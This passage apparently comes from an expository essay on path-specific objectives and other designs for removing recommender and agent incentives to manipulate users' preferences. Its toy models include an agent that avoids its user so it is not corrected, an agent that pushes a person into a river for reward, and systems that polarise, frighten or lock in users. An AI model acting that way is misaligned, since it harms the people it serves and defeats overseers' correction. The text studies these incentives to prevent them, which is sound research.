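Everything else is *robust* state, which the system may influence freely. At each step the full state is a pair (*s*, *z*), with *s* robust and *z* delicate. The reward and the next value of each part can depend on both parts and on the action.

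Someone has to decide what counts as delicate and what counts as robust, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender simulation, they treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a platform may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. But a platform can also build loyalty by getting people to use it compulsively, and a system that treats loyalty as robust keeps any incentive to do that.

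### From direct effects to path-specific effects

Path-specific objectives also require a way to measure only part of an action's effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The question is whether the drug would still help if the manufacturer could eliminate the headaches.

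To answer this, we have to imagine each patient taking the drug along with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without it. Call the treatment *x*, no treatment *x*\*, aspirin intake *Z* and recovery *Y*. The *natural direct effect* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

The first term is a nested counterfactual, with *Z* at the value it would have had under *x*\*.

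The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Removing that side effect switches off one causal path without setting anyone's aspirin intake to a chosen level, so patients would take as much aspirin as they would have without the drug, including for headaches from other causes. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would be simpler, but it would answer a different question. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug would work for this patient at a prescribed dose of aspirin, but not at their untreated intake of zero.

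A recommender's designers similarly want to remove the system's effect on opinions while leaving the user free to change for other reasons. In the two-day toy case, let *x* be the polarising post and *x*\* the ordinary one. The natural direct effect of the polarising post is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 clicks, so an objective that excludes the path through the user's opinions favours the ordinary post. The total effect of the polarising post is 1.2 − 1.0 = +0.2 clicks, and the difference of 0.3 comes from the user's stronger opinions.

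With many steps, there are many paths, and some of them cross. A post affects the click record, which affects which posts come next, which affect opinions, which affect the click record again. Pearl's *path-specific effect* handles this by letting the analyst choose a set of arrows to keep, written *G′*. Each variable has a function $f_i$ that computes it from its direct causes. The modified function is

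$$\bar f_i(pa_i, \varepsilon; G') = f_i\big(pa_i(G'),\ \overline{pa}_i(\tilde G'),\ \varepsilon\big)$$

Inputs along arrows in *G′* take the values that result from the new action, while inputs along the removed arrows take the values they would have had under the reference action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of switching from the reference action to the new one in the model with these modified functions.

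### The path-specific objective and Proposition 1

Pearl used path-specific effects to analyse causes, and Farquhar and colleagues train a system to maximise such an effect. The *path-specific objective* for an action *a* is the action's path-specific effect on the total reward *U*, compared with a default action $\bar a$. Designers have to supply the default action, the set of arrows to keep, and a policy π for the system's later steps.

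For delicate state, the arrows to remove are those that lead into it from the system's side. Within and between time steps, the main arrows are:

```
In the world:       A → S    A → Z    S → Z    Z → S    S → R    Z → R
In the objective:   A → S                      Z → S    S → R    Z → R
```

Here *A* is the action and *R* is the reward. Both versions also keep the direct arrow from action to reward and the arrows from each part of the state to its own next value.

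Proposition 1 of the paper states that maximising this objective is equivalent to maximising ordinary reward, calculated as if the delicate state had evolved as it would have under the default action.

1. Fix the later decisions. Assume that from the next step on, the system will follow π, the policy it currently expects to follow. Only the present action is still open, so the path criterion for single decisions applies.
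2. Cut the arrows from actions to delicate state and from robust state to delicate state, now and at all later steps. Cutting only the arrows from actions would leave a detour. A gripping post could keep a user on the site for longer, and the longer visit could change the user's opinions.
3. Check for an incentive. No directed path now runs from the action to the delicate state, so there can be no instrumental control incentive over it in any model with this graph.
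4. Supply the missing inputs. Run the model with the default action $\bar a$ and background variables ε, and record the delicate state at each step. Call this record $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. In this run the robust state still affects the delicate state, so the user's opinions develop as they would have done under the default.
5. Run the model again with the same ε and the candidate action *a*, setting the delicate state at each step to the recorded value, and add up the rewards.
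6. Subtract the total reward under the default action. This number is the same for every candidate action, so it makes no difference to which one is best, and the system can leave it out.

What remains to maximise is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

In the toy case with the ordinary post as the default, the ordinary post scores 1.0 and the polarising post scores 0.9. The system shows the ordinary post on the first day because it is the better post for a user with mild opinions.

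A system trained this way is optimal for a world in which some causal effects are missing, but it acts in a world that still has them. The objective removes the system's incentive to change the user, though the posts it shows may still do so as a side effect.

The path-specific objective also handles the coin flip, because both runs share the same ε. If the coin lands heads, it also lands heads in the default run, so the button goes down there and the AI makes a paperclip. Similarly, a recommender that observes a user's new interest can use it as the starting point for both runs and recommend content that matches it.

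This gain depends on knowing what would have happened to the same user under the default action, which nobody observes once the system has done something else. In a simulation, designers can run the model again. For real people, they need further assumptions, because experiments alone can't determine the quantity for effects more than one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues take this limit from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

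### Cats and pandas

The designs for recommenders came slightly earlier than the general theory. A recommender has an incentive to influence a user's opinions only if its posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect its score. Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about the first effect but can change the second. They propose a content selector that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues would call this a path-specific objective that holds the delicate state, here the user's opinions, at its starting value.

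An example from the online discussion of this design shows how much difference it can make. An app suggests five posts in turn, each linked from the bottom of the one before, and a user who doesn't click the next link leaves the site. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. The first panda post gets a click with probability only 0.4, but a user who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every further panda post. The expected clicks on each post are:

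| Post | Cats | Pandas | Pandas, with opinion held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.4 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises real clicks shows pandas, which earn about twice as many as cats. If the objective holds the user's opinion fixed, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click, so the expected total for pandas falls to 0.66 and the system shows cats. The platform loses about one click per visit, even if the user would have welcomed a new interest in pandas.

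A myopic system would also show cats in this example, but the two kinds of system can behave differently. The path-specific system still plans five posts ahead, and its score still reflects that a user who leaves can't click on anything else, because being on the site is robust state. If reading a panda post also signed the user up for a newsletter that brought in clicks every day, the path-specific objective would count those clicks, because they would come through the subscription and not through a change of opinion. A myopic system would not count them.

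The design works only if the model that predicts clicks has not learned how changed opinions affect clicks. A model trained on the app's full logs would learn that second panda posts always get clicks, and its predictions would bring the incentive back. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. In the panda example, the single-post data would give the right figure of 0.4, but a real platform limited to such data would have far less to train on.

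### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a small grid world where the delicate state is a person's position. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is open, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path is quick, but a person is standing on it next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
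|---|---|---|
| Long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent plans each step as though the person will stay where they are now. Under this assumption, when the person is on the short path, barging would not clear it and taking it would give no reward, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

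Farquhar and colleagues also ran the agent with a 10% chance of a random action at every step. Sometimes it then barges by accident. At the next step the person is in the river, so the agent plans on that basis and takes the short path. The outcomes, as average totals, were:

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Path-specific score | Reward minus 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then short path | 10 | – | −1 |
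| Path-specific, deterministic | long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random | long path, or short path after an accident | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column includes a penalty for barging that neither agent had in training. The deterministic path-specific agent does best by this measure, even though its reward is a tenth of the standard agent's. In a world this simple, designers could include the penalty in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues use it only to check the agents' behaviour, because they intend the method for states where no one can say what the penalty should be.

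The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the error-prone agent knocks the person into the water in about one run in twenty. Once that has happened, taking the short path gives the agent a total of −1, including the penalty. An agent that stuck to the long path would end on −10, and the person would still have been knocked in. The agent can also take the short path if the person falls in for an unrelated reason.

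The payoffs also allow a tie between barging first and then taking the long path, and taking the long path straight away. With the person's position held fixed, the path-specific score for barging first is 0 + 1 = 1, the same as for not barging. The agent has no reason to barge, but if delay doesn't lower the score, it has no reason to avoid barging either. Any discount on later rewards makes taking the long path straight away score higher.

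### Why this differs from keeping the user the same

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, contrast path-specific objectives with *impact measures*, which penalise a system for changing something relative to a baseline. An agent with an impact penalty tries to avoid influencing the user's preferences, while an agent with a path-specific objective tries neither to influence them nor to avoid influencing them.

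An impact penalty makes the user's preferences part of the score, so the system again has an instrumental control incentive over them. Ward and colleagues point out that such a system might stop a user from developing new interests, since these would move the user away from the baseline. In the grid world, an agent penalised for any change in the person's position could have a reason to block someone who was about to walk away. The path-specific agent would let the person go and then take the short path.

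Removing incentives to influence users can also harm them, because some of those incentives work in their favour. Take the variant of the toy case in which the polarising post gets more clicks on the first day, but strong opinions then drive people off the platform. A standard click maximiser counts this effect and shows the ordinary post. The path-specific objective is calculated as if opinions stay mild, so it scores the polarising post at 1.1 and the ordinary one at 1.0. The system therefore shows the polarising post, which polarises the user and loses the platform clicks.

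A path-specific objective removes influence that is a means to a higher score, but it can leave influence that is a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term *impact incentive* for a system's tendency to influence a variable in either way. Because side effects can remain, Ward and colleagues don't expect a path-specific objective to prevent echo chambers. They suggest combining it with other methods, but adding an impact penalty would bring back some of the incentive to keep users from changing.

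## Which unaffected user to compare with

A path-specific objective scores each action as if the system had left the user's preferences alone, but preferences also change for other reasons, such as friends, elections, illness or boredom. Designers must therefore choose a *baseline*, which is the course the user's state is assumed to take without the system's influence. Two systems with the same reward but different baselines can treat the same person in opposite ways.

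### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues propose three baselines. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the user state at the time of the decision, $s_t$ is the robust state, and $\bar z$ is the user state that the objective assumes *n* steps later. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from".

| Baseline | Assumed user state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | a record of the user state, and reason to expect little change |
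| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | a rule for how the user state usually drifts |
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | a trusted default policy $\bar\pi$, and a simulation of how users respond to it |

The distribution in the last row adds up every course of events that the default policy could produce, weighted by its probability:

$$p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t) = \sum_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{s},\mathbf{z}} \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} p(s_{t+i+1}, z_{t+i+1} \mid s_{t+i}, z_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\, \bar\pi(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i}, z_{t+i})$$

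Replacing the default policy with the system's own policy gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive to change the user returns.

In the two-day toy case, suppose that one mild user in five develops strong opinions overnight by talking to friends. A fixed-state baseline assumes mild opinions on the second day, which gives 0.5 expected clicks. A state baseline that includes the friends' influence gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. For a policy baseline, suppose the default policy chooses between the two posts at random. The half of users who see the polarising post develop strong opinions, as do a fifth of the others, so 60% have strong opinions and the expected clicks are 0.68.

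Under each of these baselines, the second-day figure is the same whichever post the system shows first, so the ordinary post always scores 0.1 clicks higher. The baseline matters more for actions that succeed only if the user holds particular opinions, such as offering a subscription to a partisan newsletter. A default can also do harm. The random policy polarises more users than their friends do, and the objective uses the resulting opinions as its baseline.

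A baseline must not depend on anything that the present action affects, because that would restore a path from the action through the user state to the score. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled choice and the others as heuristics for when designers can't simulate the whole system. In their recommender simulation, the fixed-state version used each user's starting preferences. For the state baseline, they assumed that a user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step, and for the policy baseline, they assumed a recommender that picks topics at random.

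"Fixed state" can mean either the preferences a user had on joining, which the system uses permanently, or the user's current preferences, which it freezes again at each decision. The formula above uses the second meaning. So does the agent in the barging example, which takes the short path once the person is in the river. An agent that froze the person's position at the start would always take the long path.

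### Where earlier designs fit

Several older proposals are versions of these baselines, although most of their designers were worried about reward functions rather than users. Everitt and colleagues reward their content selector using a frozen preference model, which is a fixed-state baseline.

*Current-reward-function optimisation*, in which an agent scores possible futures with its present reward function, is also a fixed-state design. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

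The design does not specify how the agent plans for its own later behaviour, which will follow the later reward function. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of planning in the grid world with rocks and diamonds. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards collecting rocks, and the function is corrected if the agent passes the user. An agent that takes the correction into account when planning will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because after a correction it would stop collecting what it now values. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

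A recommender could have the same problem. If it scores future outcomes by the user's current preferences but predicts that its later recommendations will follow the user's later preferences, it can score higher by keeping those preferences from changing. A path-specific objective avoids this because it uses the baseline user at every later step, including to predict the system's own recommendations.

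A *counterfactual reward function* is the reward function the agent would have ended up with under a fixed, safe policy. It corresponds to a policy baseline. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

This is one way to make reward learning *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent's actions don't change the reward function it expects to learn. The agent may still have an incentive to learn the reward function sooner, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could do so by forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, a recommender built this way could disregard a change of mind that came from reading a good article on the platform.

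In *decoupled approval*, a proposal meant to prevent reward tampering, the agent takes one action and receives feedback on a second, independently sampled action. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline that uses the system's own policy as the default. The feedback does not depend on the action taken, but the baseline changes as training changes the policy.

### A model in which the person's reward function changes

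The formulas for the baselines don't show which one treats people well. To compare objectives on that question, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the *dynamic-reward decision process*. It has five parts:

- a set of states *S* of the outside world
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" of the person, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
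- a set of actions *A*
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for each cognitive state θ.

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Here, each event has a separate score for each cognitive state from which the person could judge it, because people can have views about what should happen to them in a state of mind they are not in. The designers have to choose which of these scores to add up.

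In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores for each step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he is converted later, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he later loses interest. No policy is best by both sets of scores, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

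Three of the objectives they compare differ only in which Bob scores each step:

$$\text{real-time: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t} \qquad \text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0} \qquad \text{natural shifts: } \sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The natural-shifts objective therefore scores each step by the preferences Bob would have had without the system. An earlier paper on preference shifts, by some of the same researchers, estimates these preferences with a random recommender.

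If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over ten steps are:

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 100 | 800 |
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts | 100 | −1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, the system loses 100 on the first step to gain 100 on each of the other nine. A recommender rewarded for engagement maximises this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Under the other two objectives, the system does not influence Bob.

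A defender of real-time scoring who argues that converted Bob gains more than natural Bob loses might be assuming that scores from different states of mind can be added as if they were on a common scale. Natural Bob could stop the conversion by reporting a larger loss, converted Bob could then report a larger gain, and the two could keep raising their reports indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which real-time scoring favors influencing a person, even though both the unaffected and influenced versions of that person prefer inaction. The unaffected person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced person gives them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 in total, but influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the influenced person scores both actions higher.

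### Preference lock-in

Scoring outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, always showing him conspiracies scores 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000. So the system keeps him converted, although he would lose interest after one step without the system. If he returned to his natural state, the system would convert him back by showing him conspiracies.

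This is *preference lock-in*, where a system holds a user to earlier preferences that the user has outgrown or would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot. Its designers might learn what a patient values while the patient still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to maximise those values over long conversations. The chatbot may then encourage the patterns that the patient came to therapy to question. Measuring the patient's preferences again may not help, because by then the chatbot has reinforced them.

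Natural shifts work better when Bob has already been converted. Without the system, he would be a conspiracy theorist on the first step and his natural self after that. The best plan is to show him one more conspiracy and then stop, for a total of 100 + 90 = 190.

### Does ignoring preference change remove the motive to cause it?

Supporters of scoring by initial preferences argue that a system should have no reason to change the user's preferences if its objective ignores those changes. Carroll and colleagues think this is wrong, and their examples show two separate ways the argument can fail.

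In one example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. He scores this at −1. The system can't directly make him drink more, but it can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three units, so he drinks two. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and still short of his target. A system scored by his original preferences makes him anxious, since that is the way to get him to drink two units.

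The same flaw can give a system a reason to prevent change. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a robot and a person make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first the person cares only about delivering finished soups, but putting a single onion in a pot moves their preferences halfway toward that job. If the robot maximises the person's initial preferences, it may block them from adding an onion, even when the onion would help the team, because once they like adding onions they will deliver fewer soups.

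In both cases, changing or preserving the person's preferences is a means to a higher score. The designers froze the preferences used to score outcomes, but the person's real preferences still help produce those outcomes. A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline also freezes the preferences used to predict outcomes. Under this objective, the system predicts Charlie's drinking as though his target will remain at two units, so the prediction is one unit whether or not the system frightens him. Both choices score −1, so frightening him gains nothing. Likewise, the robot predicts that the person in the kitchen will keep delivering soups with or without the onion.

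Carroll and colleagues rightly list path-specific objectives as similar to natural-shifts scoring, but the natural-shifts formula uses the unaffected person only to score outcomes. Their results for Charlie, where natural-shifts scoring also leads the system to make him anxious, therefore don't carry over to a path-specific objective.

The premise can also fail without any instrumental control incentive. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the course of the person's reward functions compared with doing nothing. This includes side effects. For example, a system might keep supplying converted Bob with conspiracies because his initial preferences favour them. His continuing belief adds nothing to the score, but every optimal policy sustains it. So consistently ignoring preference change removes only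 the motive to cause it as a means to a higher score.

### The writer's curse

The hardest example for baselines comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version by Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

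If policies are scored by Derek's initial preferences, the best one is to encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one. Once he is a poet, Derek scores his life at −10 on every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to satisfy preferences he no longer holds. The policy stays the same however low his later scores are, because the initial preferences don't depend on them.

The natural-shifts baseline gives the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would never take up poetry, so he would never learn to dislike it, and his natural preferences would always include the ambition. The system therefore evaluates the life it is creating by the preferences of a baseline user who has not lived it.

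A path-specific objective doesn't protect Derek either if the system predicts that an ambitious Derek would keep writing. The assistant scores well by changing his career, and the change in what he wants is a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response from users who still trust the platform, but it disillusions them. A user who had seen only news would still trust the platform. Under a natural-shifts baseline, the system scores every piece of clickbait by that user's reaction, so it shows clickbait at every step. A system optimizing a real-time objective with a long enough horizon accounts for the disillusionment and mostly shows news.

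Real-time scoring also leaves Derek alone, so it gets Derek and the clickbait right but Bob wrong. Initial and natural-shifts scoring get natural Bob right and the other two wrong. The cases differ in whether the changed person's judgement deserves trust. Derek has learned something about poetry by trying it, and the disillusioned reader has learned something about the platform, but most people would say the system has misled Bob. None of the three formulas represents this difference.

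Some will disagree that the assistant fails Derek. He wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and some people would rather be helped with an ambition than protected from the harm it might do them. Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable but add that readers may object to such judgements. Even someone who sides with Derek's ambition might have doubts about an assistant that keeps him writing after years of regret. Carroll and colleagues also consider objectives that forbid influence altogether, or allow it only when every version of the person would approve.

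### The user who takes up politics unprompted

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a more practical objection to freezing a model of the user. If a user took up politics for reasons unrelated to the platform, the system would keep serving them based on an outdated model.

Suppose a user clicks on sports posts with probability 0.5 and political posts with probability 0.2, until a local election reverses these probabilities on the fourth day. A system that shows one post a day, using a model frozen on the first day, would show only sports posts and get 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.9 expected clicks over ten days. A system whose model was always right would get 5.0. The frozen system's own score would also be 5.0, because its model still predicts that the user clicks on sports posts with probability 0.5, so the score would not reveal the lost clicks.

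The objection is decisive against a model that designers freeze and never update, but much weaker against a baseline that restarts from the user's present state at each decision. If the system takes one day to detect the change, it gets 4.7 clicks. A fixed-state baseline is enough for this if designers refresh it.

State and policy baselines also allow planning for changes before they happen. This helps with predictable changes, such as a student losing interest in exam advice after graduating, but less with a sudden interest in politics. A rule that one user in twenty takes up politics each month doesn't identify which users will, so sport remains the best guess for each user until their clicks change.

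In theory, a policy baseline handles the election perfectly, because the real and default runs share the same background events and the user takes up politics in both. In practice, designers can only sample from an estimated distribution of what similar users tend to do.

Refreshing the baseline also creates a problem, because the user's present state includes the effects of whatever the system has already done to them. Take converted Bob again, under natural shifts. The best plan was to show him one more conspiracy and then stop. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, starting from Bob as he is, it never stops. Today's conspiracy keeps him converted until tomorrow, when the best plan again begins with one more conspiracy. He ends up as locked in as he was under his initial preferences. The system still gains nothing by converting a natural Bob, but once he has been converted,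 by accident or by someone else, the refreshed baseline includes the conversion as if it were his own.

Designers could instead run the baseline from the day the user joined, which would exclude everything the system has done since. They would then have to work out whether the user would have taken up politics anyway. They may not be able to tell from the user's clicks, which can look the same whether the election or the recommender caused the interest.

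## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective changes only what a system gains by influencing its users, whichever baseline designers choose. Real users still see the posts, and their opinions may change as a result.

In the two-day toy case, the outcome for the user depends on how many clicks the polarising post gets on the first day. Suppose that strong opinions still raise second-day clicks from 0.5 to 0.8, and that the baseline user keeps mild opinions. The ordinary post then scores 1.0 under both objectives, and the polarising post scores as follows:

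| First-day clicks on the polarising post | Real two-day total | Path-specific score | What the path-specific system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | the ordinary post |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | either post |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | the polarising post |

In every row, a click maximiser shows the polarising post and has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, since 0.3 of its total comes from changing them. The path-specific system never has that incentive, but it still polarises every user when the post gets 0.6 clicks on the first day, because those clicks alone make the post worth showing. At 0.5 the posts tie, so the user's opinions depend on how the system breaks ties. At 0.4 the system leaves the user's opinions mild.

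So a system can influence people even when it has no incentive to. This can happen by accident, through how it breaks ties between equally scored options, or as a predictable result of doing its job well.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines the *impact incentive* to cover the predictable kind. The definition compares a variable *W*, such as a user's opinion, under two policies. One is an optimal policy π, and the other is a baseline policy π′ that the analyst chooses. The analyst also chooses a distance measure δ and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on *W* if, for every optimal policy π, some setting ε of the background variables gives

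$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

Under every optimal policy, at least some users end up further than *c* from where the baseline policy would have left them.

Suppose mild opinions count as 0 and strong ones as 1, and the ordinary post is the baseline. When the polarising post gets 0.6 clicks, the path-specific system's only optimal policy moves users a distance of 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. When the posts tie, showing the ordinary post is also optimal and moves nobody, so there is no impact incentive. However, a system that breaks the tie by showing the polarising post still polarises its users.

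An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the score. An impact incentive can exist with only a fork:

```
posts shown (D) ---> user's opinion (W)
       |
       +-----------> score (U)
```

Carey proves that a graph with a single decision admits an impact incentive on *W* if and only if the decision can affect both *W* and the score. If the decision can't affect *W*, no policy changes *W*. If it can't affect the score, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not move *W* from its baseline value. If it can affect both, a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both variables equal it shows that an impact incentive is possible. The optimal policy chooses 1, which makes *W* 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 makes *W* 0.

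A path-specific objective removes the arrow from opinion to score in the causal diagram but leaves the fork, where posts affect both opinion and score. No recommender can avoid the fork by design, because its posts have to affect its score, and whether they also affect opinions depends on the people who see them. Carey gives the example of persuasive videos that users would have clicked on even before the videos changed their minds.

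The broader definition by Carroll and colleagues also covers side effects, but it compares probability distributions, while Carey's compares individual outcomes, so the two can give different results. Suppose a coin flip in each user's private life decides whether their opinions become strong, and the system's posts reverse the result. Half of all users end up with strong opinions with or without the system, so the distribution is unchanged and there is no influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition. Under Carey's definition, which compares each user with the same user under the baseline, the system has changed everyone.

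### The safety argument and its second premise

The case for path-specific objectives, as Farquhar and colleagues present it, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system trained on the objective has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state.
2. The delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.
3. So the system is unlikely to harm the delicate state.

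Their Proposition 1 establishes the first premise, but nothing in the mathematics establishes the second. They point out that earlier proposals of this kind relied on the second premise without acknowledging it.

They compare it to the difference between safety and security in computing. Some websites make users type the name of a project before deleting it. This improves safety by preventing accidents, but it doesn't stop an intruder. Requiring a secret password would improve both safety and security. Path-specific objectives suit states that are safe but not secure, which only deliberate effort can harm.

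One example can show that a state is unstable, but it is much harder to show that a state is stable. Some sequence of actions can harm any manipulable state, and a system with no incentive to influence the state could still take those actions by chance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. They think it is a reasonable assumption for parts of a system that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures. They include political preferences in the second group because, they argue, most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

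A recommender searches a large stock of content for whatever gets the most clicks, so its results are far from a random sample. If one post in a thousand is radicalising, a random recommender rarely shows one. But if that post is also the most interesting one to a user with a particular outlook, a good recommender shows it to that user every time. The second premise therefore has to hold for the actions that score best on the objective, which is a stronger requirement than holding for typical actions. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example and call the problem *incentivised side effects*.

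Content creators may also have motives that the recommender lacks. Carey considers users who become extremists because of politically motivated creators. A path-specific objective gives the system no incentive to promote or resist these creators' aims, and it will distribute their posts if people click. A propagandist who has learned what the system promotes may be able to change opinions that would have stayed stable under the recommender alone.

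### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in an environment where the second premise is false. The environment comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data, for instance by changing the users it learns from.

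The environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. A table **W** gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article, and a list **g** records how loyal each type is to the platform. At each step:

1. The simulation draws ten users, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network picks an article type for each user and earns one point per click.
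3. Users who clicked become more loyal.
4. User types become more interested in whatever the network showed them.
5. The network adjusts its weights to improve its recommendations.

A population of networks runs in this way across 20 copies of the environment. Every ten steps, the simulation replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, a method called population-based training. This method favours networks that influence their users, even if no network plans ahead. A network whose recommendations happen to make its users more predictable will get more clicks later, so the simulation is more likely to copy it. Without intervention, the networks gradually fill the platform with predictable users and make their tastes more predictable still.

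Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks get copied, treating **W** as the delicate state and **g** as the robust state. They ran each of their three baselines for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and measured how far preferences had moved from their starting point.

All three baselines slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. Loyalty still changed at about the same rate, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. The networks also predicted clicks about as well as before. A less accurate recommender would show users a more varied mix and cause less drift for that reason alone, so slower drift at similar accuracy is good evidence that the copying had been favouring networks that influenced their users.

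But preferences kept drifting under every baseline, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. The rule for how tastes change makes this unavoidable, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a user devotes 40% of their interest to a favourite topic and divides the rest equally among nine others. Each recommendation adds 0.003 to the share of the topic shown, and the simulation then rescales all ten shares to add up to one. After 100 recommendations of the favourite, its share rises to about 56%. After 100 recommendations spread evenly over the ten topics, it falls to about 32%. An accurate recommender therefore narrows this user's tastes and a random one makes them more even, although neither has an incentive to change them.

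The experiment is a fair demonstration that removing the incentive is not enough. It is weak evidence of how much influence would remain on a real platform, because the environment's designers assumed that people come to like whatever they see. It also measures change rather than harm. Farquhar and colleagues did not score the outcomes as good or bad because, as designers, they did not know what the users' preferences ought to be.

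### Context-swapping

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed their own remedy, *context-swapping*, which moves each network to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a network makes its current users more predictable, the next network to serve them gets the benefit. This resembles a policy baseline, since each network serves users whose preferences developed under another network's recommendations.

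Farquhar and colleagues identify two weaknesses. First, the networks return to each environment after a fixed number of steps and can still benefit from users they influenced on an earlier visit, so the incentive is weakened but not removed. Second, the environments diverge over time, whereas a policy baseline starts again from the user's actual state at each decision.

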